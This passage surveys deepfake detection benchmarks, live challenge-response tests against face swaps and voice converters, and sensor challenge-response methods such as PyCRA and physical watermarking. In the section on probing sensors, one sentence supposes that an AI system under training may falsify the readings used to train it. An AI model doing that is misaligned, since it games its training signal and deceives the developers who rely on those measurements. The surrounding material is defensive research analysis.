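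Someone then has to set a threshold, usually by running the detector on items already known to be genuine or fake. They might pick the score that only 1% of genuine items exceed, or the score at which the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. That shared rate is called the *equal error rate*.

A fixed threshold can misclassify photos even when the detector ranks them well. If every photo from a new phone scores 20 points higher, the fakes among them may still score above the genuine ones, but many honest buyers' photos will exceed the old threshold. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) attributes poor accuracy to this sort of mismatch between training and test data, and proposes recalibrating detectors after training.

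Accuracy alone can also make a useless detector look good. If 1% of photos are fake, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. *VendorBench-100* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the error rates for real and fake items separately.

### Fakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had come across and found suspicious. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could submit media for checking. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages from 88 websites. Seven analysts labelled the items real, fake or unknown, and the team discarded the unknowns.

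The team ran three unmodified open-source detectors for each medium, then retrained each one on 60% of the collection and tested it on the other 40%. It also tested 22 commercial models.

| | Average AUC on the detectors' original test sets | Average AUC on the 2024 material | Best AUC after retraining | AUC of the top commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
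| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The released detectors did little better than guessing. The paper's often-quoted figure for video is a 50% fall in AUC, but the averages above give 41%. Retraining recovered much of the loss for audio and video but less for images, where there were few training examples. After retraining, one image detector labeled everything fake and was still 63% accurate.

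The best commercial models reached 78% accuracy for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The image model missed 29% of the fakes, but 99% of the pictures it flagged were fake. A shop might well prefer that balance, because it would turn away few honest buyers.

These figures probably understate somewhat how well detectors work on everyday material, because people tended to submit items they could not judge for themselves. The audio figures may overstate performance, because the labels partly depend on the same kind of tool being tested. When the analysts could find no original source for a clip, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

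Chandra and colleagues also conclude that detectors fall short of human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90% or more. They infer that figure from how rarely their own labellers disagreed, but two labellers can agree and both be wrong. The labellers also used reverse image search to find original footage and read the work of professional fact-checkers, while the detectors received only the file. Part of the gap between analysts and detectors may therefore reflect the advantage of active probes over forensics.

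Some errors had a recognisable cause. Background music cut the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by 18 percentage points, mostly because they mistook more fakes for real recordings, so a forger could add music to help evade them. Released video detectors lost 31 points on clips that mixed real and fake faces.

### Video generators of 2026

The 2024 collection is now a baseline from an earlier generation of tools. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a test set from 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 imitations by seven recent video generators. They tested nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++. The detectors had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, a collection of face swaps and animated portraits, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new clips. One detector, Effort, had an AUC of 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, which means it usually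 rated real clips as more likely to be fake than generated ones.

Student volunteers also did poorly, spotting 52.6% of the fakes in DF26 over 232 labelling sessions. They called only 24% of the real videos fake, so their labels still carried some information (a likelihood ratio of about 2.2), although Shykula and colleagues describe their performance as near chance. When LTX 2.3 generated clips from a real first frame, the volunteers called 25% of them fake, about the same rate as for real footage. Three of the detectors picked up traces in those clips that the volunteers missed, with AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84.

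Two months later, Yermakov and colleagues reported that TwinD had an AUC of 0.96 on DF26, against 0.70 for the previous best detector. It also averaged 0.96 over 19 collections, with at least 0.90 on each. Its AUC was at least 0.89 on each of 17 individual generators, none of which was used in its training. Yermakov and Cech worked on both DF26 and TwinD, so DF26 is not a fully independent test. However, TwinD came first on 17 of the 19 collections, most of which were built by other groups.

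An AUC of 0.96 still allows many mistakes. If the scores of real and fake videos followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would correspond to an equal error rate of about 10%, the rate assumed for the shop's detector before forgers adapted to it.

The result also depends on which autoencoder supplied the training traces. Yermakov and colleagues tried four others, and the average over the 17 generators fell by 3 to 6 points. With one of them, the AUC on the generator FLOAT fell from 0.95 to 0.68. A detector's user can't know in advance which autoencoder will suit a new generator. Combining several might help, but the team leaves that for future work.

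### Images and speech

Image detectors similarly do worse on pictures from new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares twelve detectors, some as released and some retrained. A detector called B-Free scored 98.9 out of 100 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early generator, but 72.1 on pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Retraining raised its GPT-Image-2 score to 76.4 but lowered its Stable Diffusion score to 95.1. None of the twelve scored above 77.5 on either GPT-Image-2 or its predecessor. *DetectZoo* (2026) found that 15 image detectors all performed much worse on Chameleon, a set of realistic pictures, and that many scored close to chance.

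A change in what images show can affect a detector's accuracy as much as a change in the generator that made them. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on AI-made scientific figures, and the best one available had a mean accuracy of 53.7%. After training on figures from two generators, the best detector reached 95.6% on figures from the same two. A detector trained only on faces and landscapes may do just as poorly on a photo of a cracked mug, so a shop would benefit from testing it on refund photos before relying on it.

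Speech detectors have the lowest published error rates. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a system, trained only on open data, with a pooled equal error rate of 1.5% on 14 test sets. Its developers found that balanced sampling, extra genuine speech and, most of all, varied distortion of the training audio helped, and that the quantity of data alone did not explain the result. On a public leaderboard in October 2026, 13 systems scored above 95%, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a report by the company in first place.

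It is harder to say how well such systems would work on a phone call made with a new voice generator. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) noted in January that the established audio benchmarks contained no speech from the latest generators of 2024 and 2025. Most research used neutral, read-aloud sentences instead of laughter or whispering, and most detectors were designed for complete recordings, which a listener in the middle of a call doesn't have.

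### The Homeland Security tests

Developers usually run their own benchmarks. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead invites companies to submit products to its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), where a test facility in Maryland measures their errors. The products are meant for remote identity checks, such as opening a bank account by phone. According to Singal (2026) in *Inside DHS's RIVR*, the part of the rally that covers identity documents uses smartphone photos of genuine and counterfeit documents.

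Seven products took part in the 2025 document test. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine ones. Only one product met both standards. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes. If these rates are accurate, a document that passed the third product's check was more likely to be fake than an unchecked one, because fakes passed more than three times as often as genuine documents.

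RIVR also tested whether software could detect presentation attacks, in which an impostor holds something like a photo, screen or mask up to the camera. Passive products judge the image alone, while active ones also ask the user to do something. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of twelve passive products met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. That product accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected under 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds.

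Of the six active products, three met the standard for stopping attacks. One stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. Another accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds per transaction. The best passive product beat this active product on both kinds of error, so asking users to cooperate does not guarantee a better check. The comparison is rough, however. According to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a vendor's announcement, the passive test used stored samples, while the active test put real users through the whole procedure, where they can also make mistakes.

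Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, reports that the second round of DHS tests uses harder data and includes deepfake detection, and that DHS plans to name the vendors in the third round.

### Why performance falls

Yermakov and colleagues separated the effect of the training fakes from that of the network. They trained the same network on different kinds of fakes and tested each version on pasted faces and on fully generated videos.

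| Fakes used in training | AUC on pasted faces | AUC on fully generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| FaceForensics++ only | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Blended patches only | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Decoded copies only | 0.65 | 0.91 |

The detector trained only on seams was poor at finding decoder traces, and the reverse was also true. FaceForensics++ contains only pasted faces, which largely explains why detectors trained on it did so badly on DF26. It also explains why retraining can work so quickly. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of their nine detectors on clips from a single new generator, its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96. But retraining on LTX 2.3 instead lowered its average AUC across all generators.

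A detector may also learn something unrelated to forgery. If most genuine pictures in a collection are heavily compressed and most fakes are not, a network can score well by measuring compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that later analysis found compression and resolution shortcuts in GenImage, a widely used benchmark with millions of images. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) notes that benchmark scores keep rising without a matching improvement on fakes in circulation. Such shortcuts are one reason to pair each fake with its own original, as TwinD does.

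Forgers can also adapt to a detector after it is released. The clips in DF26 came from generators following ordinary prompts, and nobody filtered them to keep only those that fooled a detector. A forger could do this with TwinD, whose code and trained model are public, so its AUC is a poor guide to how it would then perform. Chandra and colleagues share their collection only with verified researchers because they fear that forgers would practise on it.

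Finally, the traces may be lost when an image is shared. Yermakov and colleagues included blur and JPEG compression in training, but not added noise or downscaling. Noise and downscaling hurt TwinD more than they hurt older detectors, probably because they mask the fine detail that contains decoder traces. At the strongest noise level, TwinD was no better than its predecessor. Sharing on social networks can therefore weaken its performance, but the networks also leave traces. Amerini and colleagues describe work that uses these to reconstruct where an image has been shared, which can help an analyst find a copy closer to the original.

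### The case for forensics

Detectors can screen far more material than human checkers can. TwinD processes about 1,000 frames a second on one data-centre chip, or about 2.7 million videos a day at 32 frames per video, not counting the work of finding and cropping the faces. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, digital manipulation expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake. If that is even roughly right, nobody could request a fresh view of every suspicious item. An automated query to an outside database can also be fast, but only where a relevant database exists.

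Forensics also works when the claimant is anonymous, unwilling or dead. An independent channel sometimes works in these cases too, but fresh views and live challenges cannot be used.

Retraining is quick once suitable examples are available. One training run for TwinD takes about an hour on a single chip, and the finished detector averages three runs. NIST recommends testing forensic tools again whenever new threats appear or the software changes, so an organisation should plan for repeated testing and retraining. Verifiers can also improve probes by setting harder challenges, but only until honest people begin to fail them, whereas retraining a detector doesn't require honest people to do anything more.

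Forensics is hardest to replace when a claim concerns a past event. A verifier can't ask for another angle on a conversation from two years ago. Other recordings or documents may exist, and the analysts behind *Deepfake-Eval-2024* often relied on such sources. But if only one recording remains, the verifier's only option is to examine it.

Moreover, with old recordings, the forger can no longer respond to the detector. Someone who released a fake in 2024 cannot adapt that file to a detector built in 2026, and analysts can run each new detector on it for as long as a good copy survives. This is little help to a shop that has to decide on a refund today, but it can matter a great deal to a court or a historian.

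## Laboratory tests of live challenges

On a live call, the verifier can ask the caller to do something, such as turn their head, cover one eye or whisper a sentence. In laboratory tests, such requests usually make real-time fakes easier to catch, sometimes much easier. But which requests work depends on the forger's software, and several that exposed fakes made with one generation of tools barely helped detect those made with the next.

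### Two ways to fail a challenge

*GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) describes the usual chain of programs behind a real-time face swap. One program finds the impostor's face in each webcam frame and marks key points such as the corners of the eyes. Another generates the impersonated person's face in the same pose, and a third blends it into the picture and matches the skin colour. The result goes to a virtual camera, which is software that the video-call program treats as an ordinary webcam. Voice conversion works in a similar way, with a program turning short fragments of the impostor's speech into the other person's voice.

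These programs work best on input that resembles their training data, and a challenge pushes the input outside that range. The software may then fail to produce the requested reply, for example when the generated face covers a hand held up in front of it. Or it may produce the reply with flaws, such as a smeared edge along the jaw, which a person or a detector still has to notice. The forger's *p* in the challenge formula is therefore the chance of producing the reply multiplied by the chance that its flaws go unnoticed.

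The GOTCHA experiment measured both missing actions and lost image quality in fake videos. When the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab processed videos of people putting a hand over their face, only 11% of the fakes still showed the action. With head movements, 98% did, so the verifier had to rely on lost image quality. That loss averaged 17%, compared with 10% when people sat normally. Across all the challenges, missing actions added about three times as much to the fakes' failure scores as lost quality did.

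Anyone can see a missing hand, but noticing subtle flaws takes a detector or an attentive viewer. A challenge that relies on subtle flaws therefore shares some of the weaknesses of artifact forensics.

### From DF-Captcha to GOTCHA

*DF-Captcha* (Mirsky, 2022) proposed a test for suspicious calls, modelled on the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from bots. A program sends the caller a recorded request, finds the reply in the footage and passes it to a small detector trained on genuine people doing the same task. Some suggested tasks involve physics that a face generator doesn't model, such as dropping an object or folding a shirt. Others require views or sounds that the forger probably has no examples of, such as the impersonated person singing.

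Mirsky tried some of these tasks on a program that animated a single photograph at 35 frames per second. The picture looked realistic until the person controlling it attempted them, and then it visibly broke down. This showed that the idea could work against one program, but the evidence consisted of screenshots, without a sample of users or error rates.

GOTCHA tested eight challenges on 47 people. The researchers filmed everyone doing the tasks, then used three programs to make nearly 56,000 fakes in which each participant was impersonated in turn by the others. Their software gave a fake the maximum failure score of 100 if the requested action was missing, and otherwise scored it by how much quality it had lost.

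| Request | Average failure score of the fakes |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Move the head | 27 |
| Light the face with a flash | 49 |
| Change expression | 61 |
| Put on sunglasses | 68 |
| Stick out the tongue | 82 |
| Put on a face mask | 83 |
| Press a finger into the face | 83 |
| Cover the face with a hand | 91 |

Mittal and colleagues calculated these scores by comparing each fake with a genuine video of the impersonated person doing the same task. A verifier on a call wouldn't have that video, so the table is more useful for ranking challenges than for predicting detection rates. Even with the genuine videos, the software had an AUC of only 0.80. Two existing detectors scored 0.50 and 0.54 on part of the same collection, probably because the challenges produced flaws that were absent from their training data.

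Human judges did better, with an AUC of 0.89 and an accuracy of 81%. All 43 had studied examples of typical flaws and passed a short test. Challenges raised their failure scores by 25% for DeepFaceLab's fakes, but also by 12% for genuine videos. The flash was the least useful challenge for them, because the sudden change of light made some genuine videos look fake and hid flaws in some fakes. The paper states that people and software ranked the types of challenge in the same order, but the flash ranks above head movement in its software scores.

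The team also built a stronger deepfake system by training a version of DeepFaceLab for about three weeks on more varied footage of the impersonated person and adding a component that recognises objects in front of the face. It handled several of the challenges much better, especially covered faces. But when judges saw it attempt four different challenges in a row, the failure scores they gave rose to nearly 90, far above the threshold of 37 used to separate fakes from genuine videos. A series helps because each new challenge may expose a different weakness. The published curve shows only the fakes' scores, so a verifier can't use it to estimate how many genuine callers would fail at least one challenge in the same series.

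### Patterned light and vibration

Some challenges change the scene instead of asking the caller to do something. *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing* (Guo, Wang and Lyu, 2022) uses reflections in the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The verifier briefly shows a simple shape on the shared screen. A program then finds the caller's eyes in the video, crops the irises and searches them for the same shape at several sizes. The shape will be missing if a face-swapping program generates the eyes independently of what is on the screen.

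Guo and colleagues recorded two people in various surroundings and used two programs to make fakes from the recordings. The shape appeared reliably in the reflections in the real eyes, but its correlation with the reflections in the fake eyes was close to zero. Two people are too few to estimate how often the method would wrongly reject someone.

The reflection is also tiny. Guo and colleagues calculate that it covers about 16 by 16 pixels for someone sitting 30 cm from a laptop. Their formula gives only about 4 by 4 at 60 cm. They note that a forger who knew the pattern could add it to the fake, and suggest using unpredictable or more complex patterns, such as the date and time of the meeting. It would be hard to read much text at that size, so a random choice among simple shapes seems more practical.

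Xie and Luo's system SFake, described in *Shaking the Fake* (2024), runs a phone's vibration motor in a rhythm that the verifier chooses. The phone moves only about 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, but this slightly blurs the edges in a close-up video. Face-swapping programs can copy heavy blur to some extent, but not blur this faint. The verifier's software checks whether the sharpness of the face rises and falls in the chosen rhythm.

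Xie and Luo filmed 15 people with eight models of phone and made fakes with five programs. SFake classified between 95% and 99% of the clips correctly, depending on the program, while six passive detectors ranged from 57% to 96%. These figures probably overstate SFake's accuracy somewhat. The team cut ten four-second clips from each 20-second recording, so some must overlap, and then chose the training clips at random. The same footage could therefore appear in both training and testing.

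The phones were also on stands. When someone held the phone, accuracy fell to 58% because hand tremor hid the effect. Tracking the outline of the face from frame to frame brought accuracy back to 92%. Accuracy also dropped sharply in very dim light and at resolutions below 1920 by 1080 pixels. The verifier also has to control the motor and camera of the claimant's phone, and to trust that the vibrating phone is the one filming.

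### Voice calls

In early liveness tests, callers read out a random text, on the assumption that nobody could fake the right voice quickly enough. Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, explain that this no longer works because an impostor can read the text through a voice converter. Their alternative, D-CAPTCHA, requires callers to make sounds that converters handle badly, such as humming a particular tune or clapping while talking.

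D-CAPTCHA checks that the reply sounds realistic, contains the requested task, starts within about a second and comes from the same voice as before the challenge. Without the last check, an impostor could switch off the voice converter and cough in their own voice. That check works less well for coughing and humming, which reveal little about the speaker.

The team recorded 20 volunteers doing nine tasks and converted the recordings with the most convincing of five converters. The full system was 91% to 100% accurate, depending on the task. The best passive detector reached 71% on ordinary speech with its threshold set to reject 1% of genuine clips. But the challenges didn't reliably make fakes easier to detect from the audio alone. One detector's AUC rose from 0.95 to 0.98 on the best task, while another did worse on every task than on ordinary speech. The checks on the task and the speaker's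 identity therefore probably explain much of the gain.

A year later, *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 tasks with 100 speakers and a newer converter called FreeVC. Six of the nine tasks from Yasur and colleagues no longer worked, including coughing, clapping and imitating an accent. Ten of the 20 tasks had an AUC above 0.70, averaging 0.89, compared with 0.56 for ordinary speech. The best were talking over instrumental music, cupping a hand over the mouth and pronouncing foreign words. The ten also worked against two older converters, but the team did not test commercial voice generators.

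Challenges helped human listeners too. On a selection of especially convincing clips, listeners were right about 52% of the time for ordinary speech, which is close to guessing, and between 59% and 90% of the time for the ten tasks. Their overall accuracy was 73%, while the software reached 88%. When a second group of listeners could see the software's verdict and change their minds, accuracy rose to 79%. Letting the software overrule them when it was more confident raised it to 84.5%, still below the software alone. PITCH is nevertheless meant to leave most of the decisions to people, partly because a company can't recover a call once it has hung up on a genuine customer.

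People may also be growing too suspicious. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports on a public online game in which players guess whether a clip is real. Players recognised 72.7% of genuine clips in 2021 but only 64.1% in 2026, while their accuracy on fakes barely changed. About half the clips in the game are fake, so suspicion makes more sense there than at a bank where nearly every caller is genuine. If bank staff have become equally suspicious, they will turn away many honest customers.

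### The Brno study

Mirsky tried the challenges on a live fake, but in the other challenge experiments, researchers filmed people first and made the fakes afterwards. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), from Brno University of Technology, reports a larger test in which the face swap ran during the session. The team recorded 108 sessions with six volunteers. Each volunteer took part in six sessions as themselves and twelve as an impostor, six with the program DeepFaceLive and six with FaceFusion. Together the volunteers impersonated 24 people, whom the team had matched to them by gender and ethnic group.

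Each session began with the participant holding still for two seconds. The system then requested five to nine actions, usually six, in random order, such as turning the head, smiling, covering one eye with a hand, or doing two things at once. Meanwhile, an existing detector called UCF scored the frames. It had not been trained on fakes from either program, and the team did not retrain it.

The AUC was 0.878 for the two seconds of stillness and 0.988 for the average score across the requested actions, a difference of 0.110 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.161). Using only the first five actions gave an AUC of 0.987, and leaving out any one of the six volunteers gave AUCs between 0.983 and 0.998.

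It is less clear that the gestures themselves caused the improvement. The gesture score averages at least five stretches of video, while the baseline comes from a single short one, and averaging more footage makes most detectors more reliable. This seems to matter here, since no individual type of gesture scores close to 0.988.

| Action | AUC, DeepFaceLive | AUC, FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
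| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Moving the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Separating the two explanations would require filming people holding still for as long as the gestures take. If length explains most of the gain, a bank could get it by asking customers to look at the camera for longer, which is easier for them than a series of gestures. The distinction may not matter much to a bank that only wants to catch impostors.

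Of the table's eight comparisons with holding still, only covering the face against FaceFusion has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and there the challenge made detection worse. The AUC fell by 0.069, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.180. Even if no gesture had any effect, at least one of eight independent comparisons would look significant about a third of the time. A plausible cause of the drop is that FaceFusion ran with a mask that leaves hands and other objects in front of the face untouched. Firc and colleagues did not repeat the test with the mask switched off, so they can't confirm this.

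Response time also helped distinguish genuine users from deepfakes. Genuine users typically took 3.1 seconds to pass a challenge, compared with 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 with FaceFusion. On its own, the average response time in a session had an AUC of 0.732. Timing worked best when faces were covered, which partly made up for the weaker visual evidence in those cases.

Some of the delay came from generating the fake and passing it through the virtual camera, so faster equipment should reduce it. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) examines how the forger's delay affects a test based on eye responses, treating the delay as an adjustable quantity instead of measuring real tools. With a delay of 25 milliseconds, ten rounds raise the AUC from 0.717 to 0.966, but with no delay, extra rounds add nothing. The calculation also assumes that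 the delay varies independently from round to round. A real tool may be consistently fast, and repetition would then help less.

The complete Brno system combined the detector scores with a rule that the user must finish every action in time. It accepted two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). That rejection rate is more than twice the 5% limit that the US Department of Homeland Security set for genuine users in its liveness tests. If the 36 sessions were independent, the 95% interval for false rejection would run from about 3% to 26%, but the real uncertainty is greater because the same six people supplied all of them. The measured rejection rate may also be too low, since the team left out sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were.

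Six people are enough to show that a popular challenge can fail to help against a current tool, or to reveal a large and consistent effect, such as the longer response times seen in all six. But that result is still statistically compatible with more than a third of people showing no delay. The volunteers were aged 24 to 51 and came from one broad ethnic group. These results are not enough to estimate a bank's false rejection rate among its customers or to determine which gesture is best. Firc and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and advise against treating the order of the gestures as fixed.

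### Recordings, live swaps and injected feeds

Asking for a random gesture defeats a prerecorded video, because the forger had to finish the video before the request came. In a live face swap, the impostor hears the request and makes the gesture while software replaces their face with another person's. Adding more possible gestures therefore does little to stop live swaps. A system that checks only whether the head turned left will accept a good one, so it also has to look for flaws in the picture or an unusual delay.

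An impostor can use a virtual camera to deliver either a recording or a live swap as an injection attack. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) proposes a defence that looks for signs of virtual camera software.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test defences against presentation attacks, such as a mask held up to the camera. It sets out how to report the share of attacks that a system accepts and the share of genuine users that it rejects. Firc and colleagues use these two measures, but note that the standard does not cover injected feeds, because they bypass the camera. A product can therefore do well in a test under the standard and still accept an injected face swap. In earlier research that they cite, injected video got past commercial services and mobile apps, including some that asked users to move. A buyer therefore needs separate results on injected feeds, including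 live swaps.

### How long a set of challenges stays useful

Mirsky argued that challenges would give defenders a lasting advantage, because a defender can easily add a new task, while a forger's software would have to learn to do every task well. But honest people must also be able and willing to do the task, so the software only has to handle the limited range of requests that verifiers can reasonably make of their customers.

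So far, individual challenges have not stayed effective for long. Most of the D-CAPTCHA tasks failed against the converter that the PITCH team tried a year later. Covering the face with a hand was the most effective challenge in the GOTCHA experiment but the least effective against FaceFusion in Brno. The two studies used different detectors and scores, so their figures are not directly comparable. However, a mask for objects in front of the face is the sort of improvement that had already helped the stronger deepfake system in GOTCHA.

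Mittal and colleagues predict in *PITCH* that some audio challenge will always defeat voice converters, because the software doesn't model the physics of the human vocal tract. But given enough examples, a converter might learn to imitate the sounds a vocal tract makes without modelling its physics. Yasur and colleagues are more cautious, saying that future systems may not share the limitations of current ones.

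Frankovits and Mirsky (2023), in *Discussion Paper*, considered it inevitable that deepfakes would become perfect, and expected detectors that rely on flaws to be useless within a few years. Three years later, the best passive video detector still had an AUC of 0.96 on recent generators, at least before forgers adapted to it. Their argument also applies to many of the challenges they recommend, because those challenges work by making flaws more visible. Their other proposal doesn't depend on flaws, because it checks facts about the call itself, such as where it comes from or whether the supposed caller is on the phone at that moment.

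An organisation that uses challenges should treat a good test result as a measurement against particular tools at a particular time. It should repeat the test when a major face-swapping program or voice converter changes, and stop relying on any gesture that no longer exposes live swaps better than holding still does. Such a gesture may still be worth keeping to block replayed recordings, as long as the system doesn't count it as evidence against a live swap.

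### The burden on honest callers

A single challenge is usually quick. Speaking one sentence for PITCH took about six seconds, and most of the 100 participants said they would be willing to do each of the ten effective tasks. In the GOTCHA study, 25 people rated how willing they would be to do each task in an online meeting. They were most willing to turn their heads or cover their faces with a hand, and least willing to stick out their tongues or use a flash. But these were study volunteers, and online shoppers who often refuse to send a merchant a second video may be less patient.

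Willing people sometimes fail challenges too. Evaluators in the PITCH study judged that only 86% of the genuine recordings they checked contained the requested task, and only 43% did when the task was speaking with the nose held. A system that required clear evidence of the task could therefore reject about one honest caller in seven before checking whether the voice was fake. Clearer instructions and a second attempt would probably help.

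There is little direct evidence about disabled users. PITCH lists speech variations such as lisps among the gaps in its data, and says that the system needs adjustable thresholds for people with speech impediments. Someone with limited neck movement may also be unable to turn their head far enough, and someone with a tremor or slow speech may miss a time limit. Random selection makes it harder to avoid an unsuitable task unless the user can decline it and receive another, but impostors will also ask for the replacement if it is easier to fake.

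Poor equipment causes similar problems. The PITCH team left out the music and background-speech tasks on smartphones because those tasks require a second device to play the sound. SFake loses accuracy with a low-resolution camera. Response times depend on the user's device and connection as well as on any face-swapping software, so an honest person with an old laptop and a slow network may respond as slowly as an impostor with fast equipment. Firc and colleagues recommend calibrating response times for each deployment, but one threshold for all users could still disadvantage people with the slowest connections.

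## Probing the sensors themselves

SFake shakes a phone in a secret rhythm, which tests the camera as well as the caller, because only a camera on that phone will record the shaking. Engineers use the same idea to protect cars, factories and robots by making a small random change in the world and checking that the sensor's readings reflect it. AI developers have a similar problem with the measurements they use to train a system, but in their case the system being trained may be falsifying the readings.

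### Switching the signal off

An active sensor sends out a signal and measures what comes back. Radar times an echo, for example, and some wheel-speed sensors produce a magnetic field and measure how the teeth of a passing gear disturb it. A nearby attacker can transmit a false echo or field. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) note in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* that most sensor security relies on encryption and other processing of the data. Those methods don't help against this attack, because the sensor would encrypt the false reading.

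Their test, PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), dates from 2015:

1. At a random moment the sensor stops transmitting.
2. It keeps listening. With nothing to reflect, it should pick up only background noise.
3. If the reading stays well above the noise, something else is transmitting, and the sensor raises an alarm.

An attacker cannot predict when the sensor will go silent, and needs time to notice and stop sending its own signal. In the original tests, PyCRA detected attacks on magnetic speed sensors and on RFID readers, which read electronic tags by radio.

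The test catches an attacker only if the sensor takes a reading before the attacker can react to the silence. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every 100 microseconds. An attacker who needs 350 microseconds to react spoils three readings during the silence and is caught. One who reacts in 50 microseconds stops before the next reading and goes undetected. A faster sensor can catch this attacker too, but the manufacturer has to pay for the extra speed in every unit it sells, while the attacker needs only one fast device.

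The sensor also cannot measure anything during the silences. A car at 30 metres per second travels 30 centimetres during a silence of 10 milliseconds, and long or frequent silences can make a vehicle hard to control. PyCRA also detects only false transmissions. It would miss a sheet of metal placed in front of a radar, because the metal returns a real echo that ends when the radar stops transmitting.

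### Secret random commands

Many sensors, such as thermometers, emit nothing that the verifier could switch off. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, surveys physical watermarking, a method for such sensors that Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009. It is meant to detect replay attacks on a plant, the engineering term for whatever a controller runs, such as a boiler or a robot arm. The attacker records normal readings and later plays them back to the controller while driving the plant into a dangerous state. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, did something similar to Iranian uranium centrifuges, showing the operators old readings while it changed the machines' speed.

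A controller normally predicts each reading from its recent commands and the readings so far. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual, and an unusually large residual sets off an alarm. Replayed readings came from the real plant, so they have the right noise and pattern over time. In some plants, the mismatch between the old readings and the controller's current estimate grows until the alarm sounds. In others the mismatch fades and the detection rate falls to the false alarm rate, so an alarm is no evidence of an attack.

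Physical watermarking adds a secret random number to each command:

*command sent* = *best command* + *random number*.

The controller includes the random number in its prediction. Live readings contain the plant's response to that number, whereas replayed readings contain its response to the random numbers used during the recording.

For a plant with one command and one sensor, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let *P* be the normal variance of the residual, so that the average squared residual divided by *P* is 1 when there is no attack. Under a replay attack that has been running for a while, it becomes

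1 + 2*U*/*P*, where *U* = *b*²*Q*/(1 − *α*²).

*Q* is the variance of the random numbers, *b* is how far one unit of command moves the reading, and *α* is the fraction of a mismatch that remains from one step to the next. The factor of 2 appears because the replayed reading lacks the response to the current random numbers and contains the response to the old ones.

With *b* = *P* = 1, *α* = 0.6 and *Q* = 0.32, *U* is 0.5 and the average squared residual doubles from 1 to 2. If the residuals follow a bell curve and the controller accepts a 5% false alarm rate, a single reading exposes a replay only about 17% of the time. If the controller averages the squared residuals from 50 consecutive readings, it catches more than 90% of replays at the same false alarm rate. A short attack may therefore end before the controller has enough readings to detect it.

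The random numbers also make the plant run slightly worse, because the controller is no longer sending the best commands. Liu and colleagues give the standard result that this loss of performance is proportional to *Q*. The increase in the squared residual is also proportional to *Q*, so doubling that increase doubles the loss. Where a plant has several actuators, the operator can get a larger increase for the same loss by choosing which ones to disturb. If each step is independent of the last, the best random signal moves all the actuators in one fixed combination and varies only the amount.

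Some later designs use random numbers that depend on the previous ones, which gives the designer more freedom to find an efficient signal, but each step adds less new randomness. The original scheme needs an exact model of the plant, whereas Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns the model while watermarking. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the method to plants that don't respond in proportion to their commands, and gives conditions that guarantee a certain detection performance and limit the loss of control performance.

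Some researchers have tried to avoid degrading control performance. *A Probing Signal-based Replay Attack Detection Method Avoiding Control Performance Degradation* proposes one such method. Another, which Liu and colleagues cover, leaves the commands alone and scrambles each sensor's output, which a matching filter at the controller then restores. This doesn't degrade control in normal operation, but the check is narrower. It can reveal that someone has replaced the data on the way from the sensor to the controller, but not that someone has manipulated what the sensor measures. If someone holds a lighter under a thermometer, the sensor scrambles the false temperature correctly and the filter restores it.

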